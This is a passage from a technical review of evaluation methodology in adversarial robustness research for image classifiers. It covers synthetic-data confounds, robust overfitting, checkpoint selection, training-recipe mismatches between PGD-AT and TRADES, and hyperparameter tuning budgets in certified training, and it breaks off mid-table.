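Naming the generator does not fully specify the synthetic data. With EDM, cutting the number of sampling steps from 20 to 5 lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 57.78%. For their smaller sets, Wang and colleagues also generated five million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top-scoring fifth in each class. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same generated image files, with the same labels and the same share of original images in each batch, and defines an epoch the same way for all methods. Wang and colleagues fix an epoch at 50,000 images, for example 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so adding synthetic data does not add weight updates.

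Pan and Yao ban outside data, including synthetic images, which removes the confound but limits the conclusions to small training sets. Testing whether a new loss still helps when generated data is added requires four runs: the new loss and the baseline, each with and without the same generated images.

### Near-copies of test images or better coverage?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, question whether the gains from synthetic data are real. They compared images in feature space and report that the synthetic sets are much more similar to the test set than the original training images are. They also report that robustness improves most on the test images with the closest synthetic counterparts, and that training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the most similar 1%, can give about as much robustness as training on the whole set. They call this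 an "Implicit Information Advantage". In effect, networks train on near-duplicates of test images, so benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness generalises.

The number of generated images can explain the similarity without any leak, as Pan and colleagues partly acknowledge when they attribute it to large-scale random generation. If images vary in *d* independent ways, the distance from a test image to the nearest of *N* random images shrinks roughly as *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. For *d* = 10, going from 50,000 images to 50 million would halve that distance. The same would happen with 50 million new photographs, which would not be considered leaked data.

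Theory also predicts that similar images should be the useful ones. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, define the average robustness Rob(*h*, *D*) of a classifier *h* on a distribution *D* as the mean distance from an image to the nearest input that *h* gets wrong. For a real distribution *D* and a synthetic one *D̃* with the same mix of classes, they prove that

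$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance obtainable by pairing real images with synthetic images of the same class, averaged over the classes. The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because if two images of one class are a distance *t* apart, their distances to the nearest error can differ by at most *t*. Robustness learned on synthetic images therefore carries over well when those images lie close to real ones.

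Sehwag and colleagues could not compute this distance directly, so they trained a network to tell real images from synthetic ones while an attacker altered both. The faster the network's accuracy fell as the attacker's limit grew, the closer the two distributions had to be. This measure predicted which generators would help most, whereas FID did not. (In Gowal and colleagues' results, too, StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but gives less robustness.) Selecting synthetic images by their closeness to the real data also worked better than selecting them at random.

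Sehwag and colleagues measured closeness to the real distribution, while Pan and colleagues measured closeness to particular test images. A generator that covers the distribution well will score highly on both measures. Establishing leakage would require showing that synthetic images are closer to the test set than to other real images the generator has never seen. Gowal and colleagues' neighbour counts suggest no such bias, since DDPM images are almost equally likely to have a training image or a test image as their nearest neighbour, although the generator had seen only the training images. They warn that feature distances are crude, but they reached similar conclusions with a second feature space.

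Averages can look balanced even when a few synthetic images are copies of training images. *PRIVET* (2025) looks for these copies by measuring the distance from each synthetic image to its nearest training image and to its nearest test image, then comparing the two sets of distances to check whether the smallest training distances are unusually small. This method found memorised images among otherwise ordinary samples from a diffusion model trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Copies of training images matter for testing if the original training set contains near-duplicates of test images, because the generator can then produce more of those near-duplicates.

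The 1% result needs a control before it can count as evidence of leakage. Selecting training images by their similarity to the test set uses information about the test set, so it gives the network an unfair advantage even if training on the full collection would not. A random 1% of a large collection may also be enough to produce most of the gain. Wang and colleagues reached 54.37% with no generated images, 62.76% with 500,000 and 64.53% with 50 million. With 1% as many images, they got more than four-fifths of the gain without any selection for similarity to the test set.

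The published findings are therefore at least as consistent with better coverage as with leakage. If only training images were used to build the generator, the labels and the filter, the test images are as new to the pipeline as any other photographs from the same source, and the score is a fair estimate of performance on such photographs. Pan and colleagues have a stronger argument about rankings. A network trained on 50 million extra images has an advantage over one trained without them, so its higher score is weak evidence that its training method is better.

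### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so researchers commonly train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continued adversarial training can reduce robust test accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 run with PGD-AT, which lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% soon after the first reduction and then declined to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting, which is distinct from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training.

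| Dataset and method | Limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), PGD-AT | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.9% | 49.4% | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, PGD-AT | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The two CIFAR-10 rows show that the choice of checkpoint can decide a comparison. PGD-AT leads by 0.9 points if both methods use their best checkpoint, and TRADES leads by 0.8 if both use their last. If TRADES uses its best and PGD-AT its last, TRADES leads by 7.3 points. Rice and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress since PGD-AT came from this kind of mismatch. The published TRADES result of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint. When they also stopped PGD-AT early, with the same architecture and 20-step attack,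 it reached 57.7%.

The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons of remedies for overfitting. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues tuned weight decay, Cutout and mixup separately. At the end of training, the three scored 44.8%, 51.2% and 50.9%, which makes Cutout look more than six points better than weight decay. At their best checkpoints, they scored 53.6%, 53.3% and 53.7%, close to the 53.3% that PGD-AT reached without any of them. These remedies mostly reduced the late decline, which early stopping alone avoids.

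Generated data also reduces the decline. Wang and colleagues measured this effect under AutoAttack by training WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different amounts of generated data.

| Generated images | Epoch of best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
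| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 images or more, it no longer matters whether the best or the last checkpoint is reported. The measured gain from the data still depends on that choice, since a million generated images raise the score by 9 points at the best checkpoint and 18 at the last. Generated images also change the best length of training. In a related experiment without them, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, lengthening it from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the score from 63.69% to 67.31%. Overfitting can still return at larger scale, as Wu and colleagues saw on ImageNet, where the loss began to oscillate.

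### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Many papers chose their best checkpoint by its test accuracy, which makes the reported score too high. A checkpoint's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which images are in the test set, so choosing the highest measured accuracy favours checkpoints with a positive error. If 100 checkpoints were equally accurate and their errors were independent with standard deviation σ, the highest measured accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.5σ on average. In practice, checkpoints from one run misclassify many of the same images, so the inflation is usually much smaller.

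In one experiment, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, only 0.2 points below the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The difference was small even though an accuracy near 50% estimated from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The validation and test curves had similar shapes, and the peak was clear.

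Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy probably inflates the result more for a method whose accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, or whose developers test more checkpoints. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training data, robust accuracy averaged 52.9% at the end of training, with a spread of 4.3 points, but peaked at 59.8% on the test set. Part of the difference may come from networks that really are better, which a validation set would also find, and the rest is due to chance.

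The same bias arises when researchers choose settings by test accuracy. Wang and colleagues tabulate test accuracy for several values of β and of label smoothing, which softens the training labels, and adopt the values with the highest robust accuracy. In certified training, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that tuning on the test set had led earlier evaluations to substantially overestimate performance.

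### A clean data protocol

Before training, Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny ImageNet for validation. For every method, they keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. The following steps extend this protocol to experiments with additional data.

1. Split the original training set once, before training anything, and publish the list of validation images. Use the same split for every method and seed.
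2. Train the generator, the labelling classifier and any filter on the training part only. If any of them has learned from other images, name the source.
3. Search all added images, real and generated, for near-duplicates of validation and test images.
4. Give every method the same original and added images, in the same proportions and with the same augmentation. If augmentation is part of a new method, test the baseline with it too.
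5. Save checkpoints at the same intervals for every method, and choose among them with one attack on the validation images.
6. Run the final attack on the test set once, on the chosen checkpoint. Report the last checkpoint as well, without using its score to change the choice.

Step 2 is stricter than common practice. Gowal and colleagues chose checkpoints with 1,024 validation images, but their CIFAR-10 generators had been trained on all 50,000 training images, including those 1,024. The synthetic images may therefore resemble the validation images more than new images, which could inflate the validation accuracy of networks trained on the synthetic data. This overlap does not contaminate the test score, and with a million generated images the choice of checkpoint hardly matters. The risk is greater with smaller synthetic sets, or when researchers use validation accuracy to compare a method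 that uses synthetic data with one that does not.

Step 5 also requires selecting checkpoints with an attack that does not greatly overestimate robustness. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method ELLE averaged 50.74% under the 10-step PGD attack but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three seeds. At least one of its chosen checkpoints must have been far less robust than its PGD score indicated. Using a stronger attack on the 1,000 validation images might have led to a different checkpoint, with a fraction of the computation needed to attack the full test set.

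## How shared training settings change the ranking

Two methods can share a backbone, training images and a checkpoint rule and still differ in learning rate, weight decay, batch size and other settings that papers usually list in an appendix. In 2020, Pang and colleagues showed that these settings can matter more than the choice of method. They had noticed that Rice and colleagues' version of PGD-AT scored well above Mądry and colleagues' version even without early stopping, so something else in the training recipe had to be raising its score.

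### Changing one setting at a time

In Pang and colleagues' survey of 21 published recipes, initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. Nine recipes used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴. Only two stopped training early. Four used warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate or the attacker's limit at the start of training. Pang and colleagues trace the popularity of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to Mądry and colleagues, while 5 × 10⁻⁴ is common throughout deep learning. In many cases, then, a method's weight decay probably comes from the code its developers started with.

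In their own experiments, they followed Rice and colleagues in using PGD-AT with batches of 128 images, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, an initial learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, ReLU, no label smoothing and batch normalisation in train mode. Each run lasted 110 epochs, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. They reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, so late overfitting does not explain the differences below. The table gives results for WRN-34-10 when they changed one part of this recipe.

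| Change to the default recipe | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| Weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Batch size 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% | – |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 86.47% | 55.49% | – |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
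| Learning-rate warmup, 10 epochs | 86.35% | 56.31% | 51.96% |
| Attack-limit warmup, 10 epochs | 86.66% | 56.25% | 51.88% |
| Training attack stopped early | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |

Reducing the weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ lowered accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack but hardly changed clean accuracy, so someone monitoring only clean accuracy would have missed the drop.

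The batch-size results show why changing one setting at a time can be misleading. With a fixed number of epochs, quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of weight updates to a quarter. At the original learning rate, this lowered accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points. When the learning rate was also quadrupled, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, so most of the drop came from combining a large batch with an unscaled learning rate. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, lost 5.7 points, but it was tested with only one initial learning rate, 0.0001, and a schedule chosen for another optimiser. Better settings might recover some of that loss.

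Label smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy on this network by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Because smoothing can make gradient-based attacks less effective without making a network more robust, Pang and colleagues checked it on ResNet-18 with 1,000-step PGD attacks and ten restarts. A smoothing of 0.2 still raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Warmup of either kind changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than half a point.

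Stopping the training attack early, soon after it fools the network, raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points. It lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points under PGD but by 2.0 points under AutoAttack, so the PGD test missed most of the lost robustness.

Small gains from individual training settings were not additive. Replacing ReLU with Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 points and label smoothing of 0.2 raised it by 0.8, but using both raised it by only 0.7.

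### PGD-AT and TRADES with matched and mismatched settings

Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES with different weight decays, so we can work out how much mismatched weight decay distorts its comparison with PGD-AT. The four scores below are AutoAttack accuracies for WRN-34-10 at 8/255, with ReLU and train-mode batch normalisation.

| Weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% |
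| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% |

With matched settings, TRADES leads by 2.2 points at the lower weight decay and by 1.6 at the higher one. If only PGD-AT has the higher weight decay, TRADES trails by 1.3 points. If only TRADES has it, TRADES leads by 5.1. The mismatched margins combine the effect of the method with the effect of the setting:

$$5.11 = 1.64 + 3.47 \qquad\qquad -1.25 = 1.64 - 2.89$$

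TRADES with the higher weight decay beats PGD-AT with the lower one by 5.1 points, but more of that margin comes from weight decay than from the method. The higher weight decay improves PGD-AT by 3.47 points and TRADES by 2.89. When both methods use it, TRADES leads by 1.64 points.

Researchers were making a comparison much like the one that put TRADES behind. The TRADES code uses a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues trained PGD-AT with 5 × 10⁻⁴. The two setups also differ in batch-normalisation mode and in how they draw the random start of the training attack. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on WRN-34-10 and changed only its weight decay, it averaged 53.94% over five seeds. That was higher than any model trained without extra data on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, including several with larger networks. Readers cannot detect this disadvantage from a leaderboard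 of released models, because each model was trained with its own settings.

Even rounding the attacker's limit can change the result a little. The original TRADES code sets the limit to 0.031, slightly below 8/255. When retrained and tested at 0.031, the same method averaged 54.28%, about 0.3 points more than at 8/255.

### Whether later work confirms the problem

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study at about the same time in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and chose checkpoints on held-out images. PGD-AT averaged 50.80% over ten runs, while TRADES scored 51.91% and MART 51.93%. They picked the better of two runs for TRADES and MART, but that would add only about a tenth of a point. TRADES thus beat PGD-AT in both studies once the recipes matched.

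Gowal and colleagues also found that averaging the weights during training improved PGD-AT about as much as switching to TRADES did. A paper that averaged the weights only for its own method, and not for the baseline, could report a gain of that size even if its loss function were no better. MART lost its advantage when they added 500,000 photographs, scoring 58.25% against 58.41% for PGD-AT and 59.45% for TRADES.

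Parts of Pang and colleagues' recipe have since become common defaults. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses their 110-epoch schedule for some experiments and 200 epochs for others, to match competing methods. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) trains both PGD-AT and TRADES for 110 epochs with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, varying only the training objective. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) still trains TRADES with an older weight decay setting of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

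Mismatched comparisons still appear. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports results side by side for three methods, each trained on ResNet-18 with a different recipe and tested with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Method | Weight decay | Initial learning rate | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 150 | 49.43% |
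| MART | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 120 | 52.99% |
| TRADES | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 | 200 | 50.83% |

MART's 3.6-point lead over PGD-AT could come from the loss or the recipe. It could also be chance, because all the experiments used one fixed seed. Jung and Szyller mainly test how easily an attack can make the network return to the correct label on training images that they deliberately mislabelled. The attack succeeds on 91% of the mislabelled images that the network learned with PGD-AT and 64% with TRADES, and the recipes may account for part of that difference.

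Running each method with its public code and standard settings is a sensible way to reproduce published work. It does not make the comparison fair, however, because the developers may have tuned their methods on different networks and with different amounts of effort.

### Why robust accuracy is more sensitive than clean accuracy

In the weight-decay experiment, clean accuracy varied by 0.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8. A simple approximation helps to explain the difference. Let the margin *m*(*x*) be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network classifies the unaltered image correctly whenever *m*(*x*) is positive. Under attack, the margin has to stay positive for every permitted alteration. Jung and Szyller, who use this approximation to find fragile images, estimate the lowest margin an attacker can reach as

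$$m(x)-\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute gradients over all colour values. Suppose the margin is 1. If the gradients sum to 25, an attack at 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.78 and fails. If they sum to 40, it lowers the margin by 1.25 and succeeds. Clean accuracy is the same in both cases. A setting that makes the network's scores change more steeply around an image can therefore reduce robust accuracy without affecting clean accuracy.

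Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the input space and found that stronger weight decay left more room between images and the decision boundary, which fits this explanation. Overfitting also plays a part, since networks with weaker weight decay learn faster at first but lose robust accuracy sooner. To test whether this timing was the whole cause, the researchers lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 for the two weaker settings, just before overfitting began. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the default network but were still less robust. Networks trained in the ordinary way also reached similar clean accuracy at all three weight decays.

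Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, connect these settings with the methods themselves. They measured how much the loss under attack rises when small random changes ν are made to the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The flatness measure limits the weight change in each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's size, so rescaling the weights does not affect the result. A low value means that the loss is flat around the trained weights. On CIFAR-10, flatter networks were generally more robust on new images. Weight decay, label noise, TRADES and MART were all associated with flatter loss.

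This is a correlation, but it suggests that a training setting and a new loss can provide some of the same improvement. If so, a new loss would gain more over a baseline with weak weight decay than over one with a well-chosen value. Using the same weak value for both methods would not remove this problem.

### Why a shared recipe is not neutral

Researchers usually take a shared recipe from earlier work, where someone tuned it for one method, often PGD-AT. How much the recipe favours that method depends on how its settings interact with the other methods' losses. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the higher weight decay helped PGD-AT only slightly more than TRADES, but the gains were much smaller for two methods that need less compute. Under AutoAttack, FastAT, Wong and colleagues' single-step training, gained 1.1 points, and FreeAT, which uses each gradient computation to update both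 the attack and the weights, gained 1.4. PGD-AT's lead over FastAT therefore grew from 5.7 points to 8.1. The loss may not explain the wider gap, because FastAT also had a different learning-rate schedule and trained for only 15 epochs, which left less time for overfitting.

*Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the best values depend on the training data and the network, and warned against universal settings. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) adds evidence that they also depend on the training objective. For networks trained first on unaltered images and then on attacked ones, it found that choosing the batch size, learning rate and momentum separately for each phase gave lower error than using the same values in both. Part of the benefit may come from starting the second phase with a trained network, which needs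 smaller changes.

Single-step methods are a more extreme case. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) propose SORA, which adapts the size of the attack step during training. They kept SORA's settings fixed across datasets and gave each older method the best single configuration from previous work. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for SORA and two older methods: N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the attack step, and AAER, which penalises attacked images whose loss is abnormally low.

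| Method | ImageNet-100 | PathMNIST (medical images) |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 15.52% | 1.90% |
| AAER | 17.18% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 18.56% | 35.54% |

The three methods are within about three points of each other on ImageNet-100, but the older two collapse on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods, but found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or values that significantly lowered performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10. They argue that a fast method should work without retuning, because a long search uses up the time that fast training saves. That requirement is reasonable for practical use, but it also suits SORA, because its developers could choose its fixed settings knowing these datasets.

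The length of training can also favour one loss. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the three best combinations of backbone and method after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning all used TRADES. After five epochs, the best combination used TRADES and the next two used PGD-AT. When training changed only the final layer, the best combination used PGD-AT. The study tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination, so a badly chosen shared value does not explain these changes. However, the leading backbones also differed.

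The best learning rate can depend on the kind of attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied attackers who cannot see inside the network. Lower learning rates improved robustness by up to 64% against transfer attacks, which craft the altered image on a different network, while higher rates improved it by up to 28% against attackers who repeatedly query the target. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to higher learning rates producing smoother networks, which are harder to attack through queries but more vulnerable to images crafted on other smooth networks. They worked mostly with networks that had no adversarial training, so these figures may not apply to PGD-AT or TRADES.

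### Repeating the comparison under several recipes

Running the whole comparison under two or three training recipes would test directly for these interactions. Pang and colleagues' results allow a small version of this test on two networks, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Weight decay | Batch-normalisation mode | PGD-AT | TRADES | Lead of TRADES in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 |
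| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | eval | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.87 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.15 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | eval | 53.14% | 54.39% | 1.25 |

TRADES leads in every row, so its advantage over PGD-AT does not depend on any one of these recipes. The advantage is largest at the lower weight decay on both networks, which would be expected if TRADES and weight decay have partly overlapping effects.

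To check whether such a change could be due to chance, subtract the lead under one recipe from the lead under the other:

$$I=(B_1-A_1)-(B_2-A_2)$$

*A* and *B* are the scores of the two methods, and the subscripts identify the recipes. If each score is the average of *n* independent runs, and single runs vary with standard deviation σ, the standard error of *I* is 2σ/√*n*. Gowal and colleagues measured a σ of 0.23 points for PGD-AT, which would give a standard error of 0.46 points with one run per score. For the two weight decays in train mode, *I* is 0.58 on WRN-34-10, which could easily be chance, and 1.19 on WRN-34-20, which is harder to attribute to chance. Five runs per score would reduce the standard error to about 0.21.

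A full test would proceed as follows.

1. Choose the recipes before seeing any results. Include the one published with each method, so that no method has to run only on settings tuned for a competitor.
2. Train every method under every recipe, with the same backbone, data, checkpoint rule and set of seeds.
3. Report every score and the lead within each recipe.
4. If one method leads under all the recipes, limit the claim to the range they cover. If the lead changes sign, report the ranking separately for each recipe and tune the methods individually before making a general claim.

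Two or three recipes can still miss the settings a particular method needs. For example, Jung and Szyller used a weight decay for MART that is seven times the highest value in the table above.

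## Giving every method the same chance to be tuned

Repeating a comparison under several shared recipes shows how much the ranking depends on the recipe, but not how well each method would do with settings chosen for it. Measuring that requires a separate search for each method, and the result then depends on how long the researchers search and which values they allow.

### Two questions about the same methods

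Pan and Yao's benchmark uses the same fixed recipe for every method. This suits someone who already has a working recipe and wants to know, without running more experiments, which method to use with it. The approach takes little compute, since twenty methods with three seeds each need only 60 runs per dataset. Readers can see the settings in a short table, and researchers have few chances to favour their own method once they have chosen the recipe.

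Tuning each method separately shows which one gives the best results for a stated amount of tuning effort. It reduces the advantage that a shared recipe gives to methods resembling the one it was designed for. However, it requires far more training runs. Trying 20 configurations for each of 20 methods takes 400 runs, before any are repeated with a new seed. Searching a different set of values can also change which method wins.

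A method can do worse than a baseline when both use the same settings but better when both are tuned, and both results can be correct. A paper that tunes its own method but runs the baselines with their published settings makes neither comparison.

### What retuning did to certified training

CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, is the most thorough test of separate tuning in this field. Certification takes so much computation that papers on certified training usually copied older methods' scores from earlier publications, even when the verifier or its time limit had changed. Mao and colleagues put six certified methods and two adversarial ones into a single codebase, trained the same seven-layer network with each, and gave one verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image.

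All the methods share one form of training loss:

$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{clean}}+w\,L_{\text{robust}}+L_{\text{reg}}$$

The weight *w* sets the balance between unaltered and attacked images, and the last term penalises large network weights. The methods differ in the robust term. IBP uses only the loss computed from interval bounds. MTL-IBP uses (1 − τ) times the PGD loss plus τ times the IBP loss.

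While rebuilding the methods, Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The first arises when a batch is too large for memory and the program adds up gradients from several smaller parts before updating the weights. The older code normalised each part by its own mean and variance instead of those of the full batch. The second fault was that the statistics changed between the clean loss and the robust loss within a single update. The two losses then came from slightly different networks, and training with any *w* between 0 and 1 did not work properly. CTBENCH computes the statistics once per batch and uses them for the attack and both losses. Published lists of settings don't include these details, so a reader could find them only by going through the code.

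Networks trained with the published settings also often overfitted. Mao and colleagues therefore searched for the weight penalty strength, the value of *w* and the method-specific parameters that gave the highest certified accuracy. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead over IBP, in percentage points, before and after this search.

| Dataset and limit | Certified lead, earlier papers | Certified lead, CTBENCH main run | Certified lead, CTBENCH three-seed mean | Clean-accuracy lead, three-seed mean |
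|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 | 12.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 4.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 | 9.57 |

The large advantages remain after retuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the earlier papers reported certified accuracies of 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 52.85% for IBP, while CTBENCH reported 64.41% and 55.99%. Retuning helped IBP more, but MTL-IBP still leads by more than eight points, far more than a change of seed could produce. Its lead on Tiny ImageNet also remains.

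When every method gets the same chance to be tuned, the small certified advantages mostly disappear. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP failed to certify 6.90% of the test images in the earlier papers and the best methods failed on 6.38%, so IBP had 8.15% more errors. In CTBENCH, IBP fails on 6.20% and TAPS, which applies interval bounds to the first part of the network and PGD to the rest, fails on 6.05%. IBP's excess falls to 2.48%, or 15 images out of 10,000. Averaged over three seeds, the gap is 0.08 points, less than the standard deviation of either method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified lead is also within the noise, but its clean accuracy is still about five points higher, which is a good reason to prefer it.

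Retuning also changed the order of the methods in between. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP, an older method with slightly tighter bounds than IBP, scored 17.93% before retuning, almost the same as IBP. Retuning raised it to 22.14%, above SABR (which applies interval bounds to a small region around an attacked image) and TAPS, both of which had led it by at least 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the three strongest methods average 63.62%, 63.96% and 64.00% over three seeds, too close to rank.

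### How much of the change came from tuning

CTBENCH changed the code and the settings together, and Mao and colleagues argue that nobody can fully separate the two effects. Correcting the batch normalisation makes values of *w* below 1 usable, which gives the search a larger range of settings to cover. The earlier papers also reported the best of three seeds, while CTBENCH's main results use one fixed seed, so even identical settings would not reproduce the old scores.

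They give one partial breakdown, for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The earlier paper reported 93.10%, the same settings in the new code gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. The search chose *w* = 1, which the older code also used, so most of the gain probably came from tuning.

A second experiment suggests that the code matters much more. Mao and colleagues used both codebases to train a smaller, five-layer network with settings tuned on the larger one. In the older code, MTL-IBP certified 91.45% and IBP 81.81%. In CTBENCH, IBP was slightly ahead, with 92.88% to MTL-IBP's 92.49%. The transferred settings may have suited the older IBP code especially badly, but a researcher who used only that code would have credited the whole gap of almost ten points to the method.

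CTBENCH's scores are probably a little too high. In 23 of the 30 combinations of method and dataset setting, the certified accuracy in the main results is above the three-seed average, compared with about half expected by chance. We would expect this if the search picked settings that happened to work well with the fixed seed. Mao and colleagues also certified the final networks on the same validation images they had used to adjust the weight penalty. These effects are too small to explain a lead of eight points, but they could easily explain a lead of 0.1 points.

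### Defining the tuning budget

A fair search needs a definition of "the same effort". Suppose a method has a set of allowed configurations, the search space, and researchers try *n* of them, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. Each trial produces a validation score *V*(*h*) at a cost *c*(*h*). The search selects the best configuration and has a total cost *C*:

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h_1,\dots,h_n}V(h_i)\qquad\qquad C=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c(h_i)$$

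Researchers can give each method the same number of trials, *n*, or the same total compute, *C*. The choice matters when one method's trials take longer than another's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues took about 39 hours to train and certify one network with IBP and 85 with MTL-IBP, using one GPU. In 850 hours, that GPU could complete ten trials of MTL-IBP or 21 of IBP.

Running one configuration with three seeds and reporting the best result counts as three trials. The definition also needs a single score to maximise. CTBENCH uses certified accuracy and treats clean accuracy as a bonus, while a multi-objective search would keep every configuration that offers a better trade-off between the two.

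### Why the winner can change with the number of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the score a method can be expected to reach after each number of trials, rather than only its final best score. Their formula assumes random search, in which each configuration is an independent draw from the search space. If one trial scores at most *v* with probability *P*(*V* ≤ *v*), then all *n* trials do so with probability *P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. The probability that the best score is exactly *v* is the difference between two such terms, which gives

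$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^{*}]=\sum_{v}v\,\big(P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n\big)$$

In an invented example, method A is easy to tune, and a random configuration gives a robust accuracy of 49% or 50% with equal probability. Method B gives 52% with one configuration in five and 40% with the rest. The best of *n* trials for A is 49% only if every trial gives 49%, so its expected best score is 50 − 0.5ⁿ. For B, it is 52 − 12 × 0.8ⁿ.

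| Trials per method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
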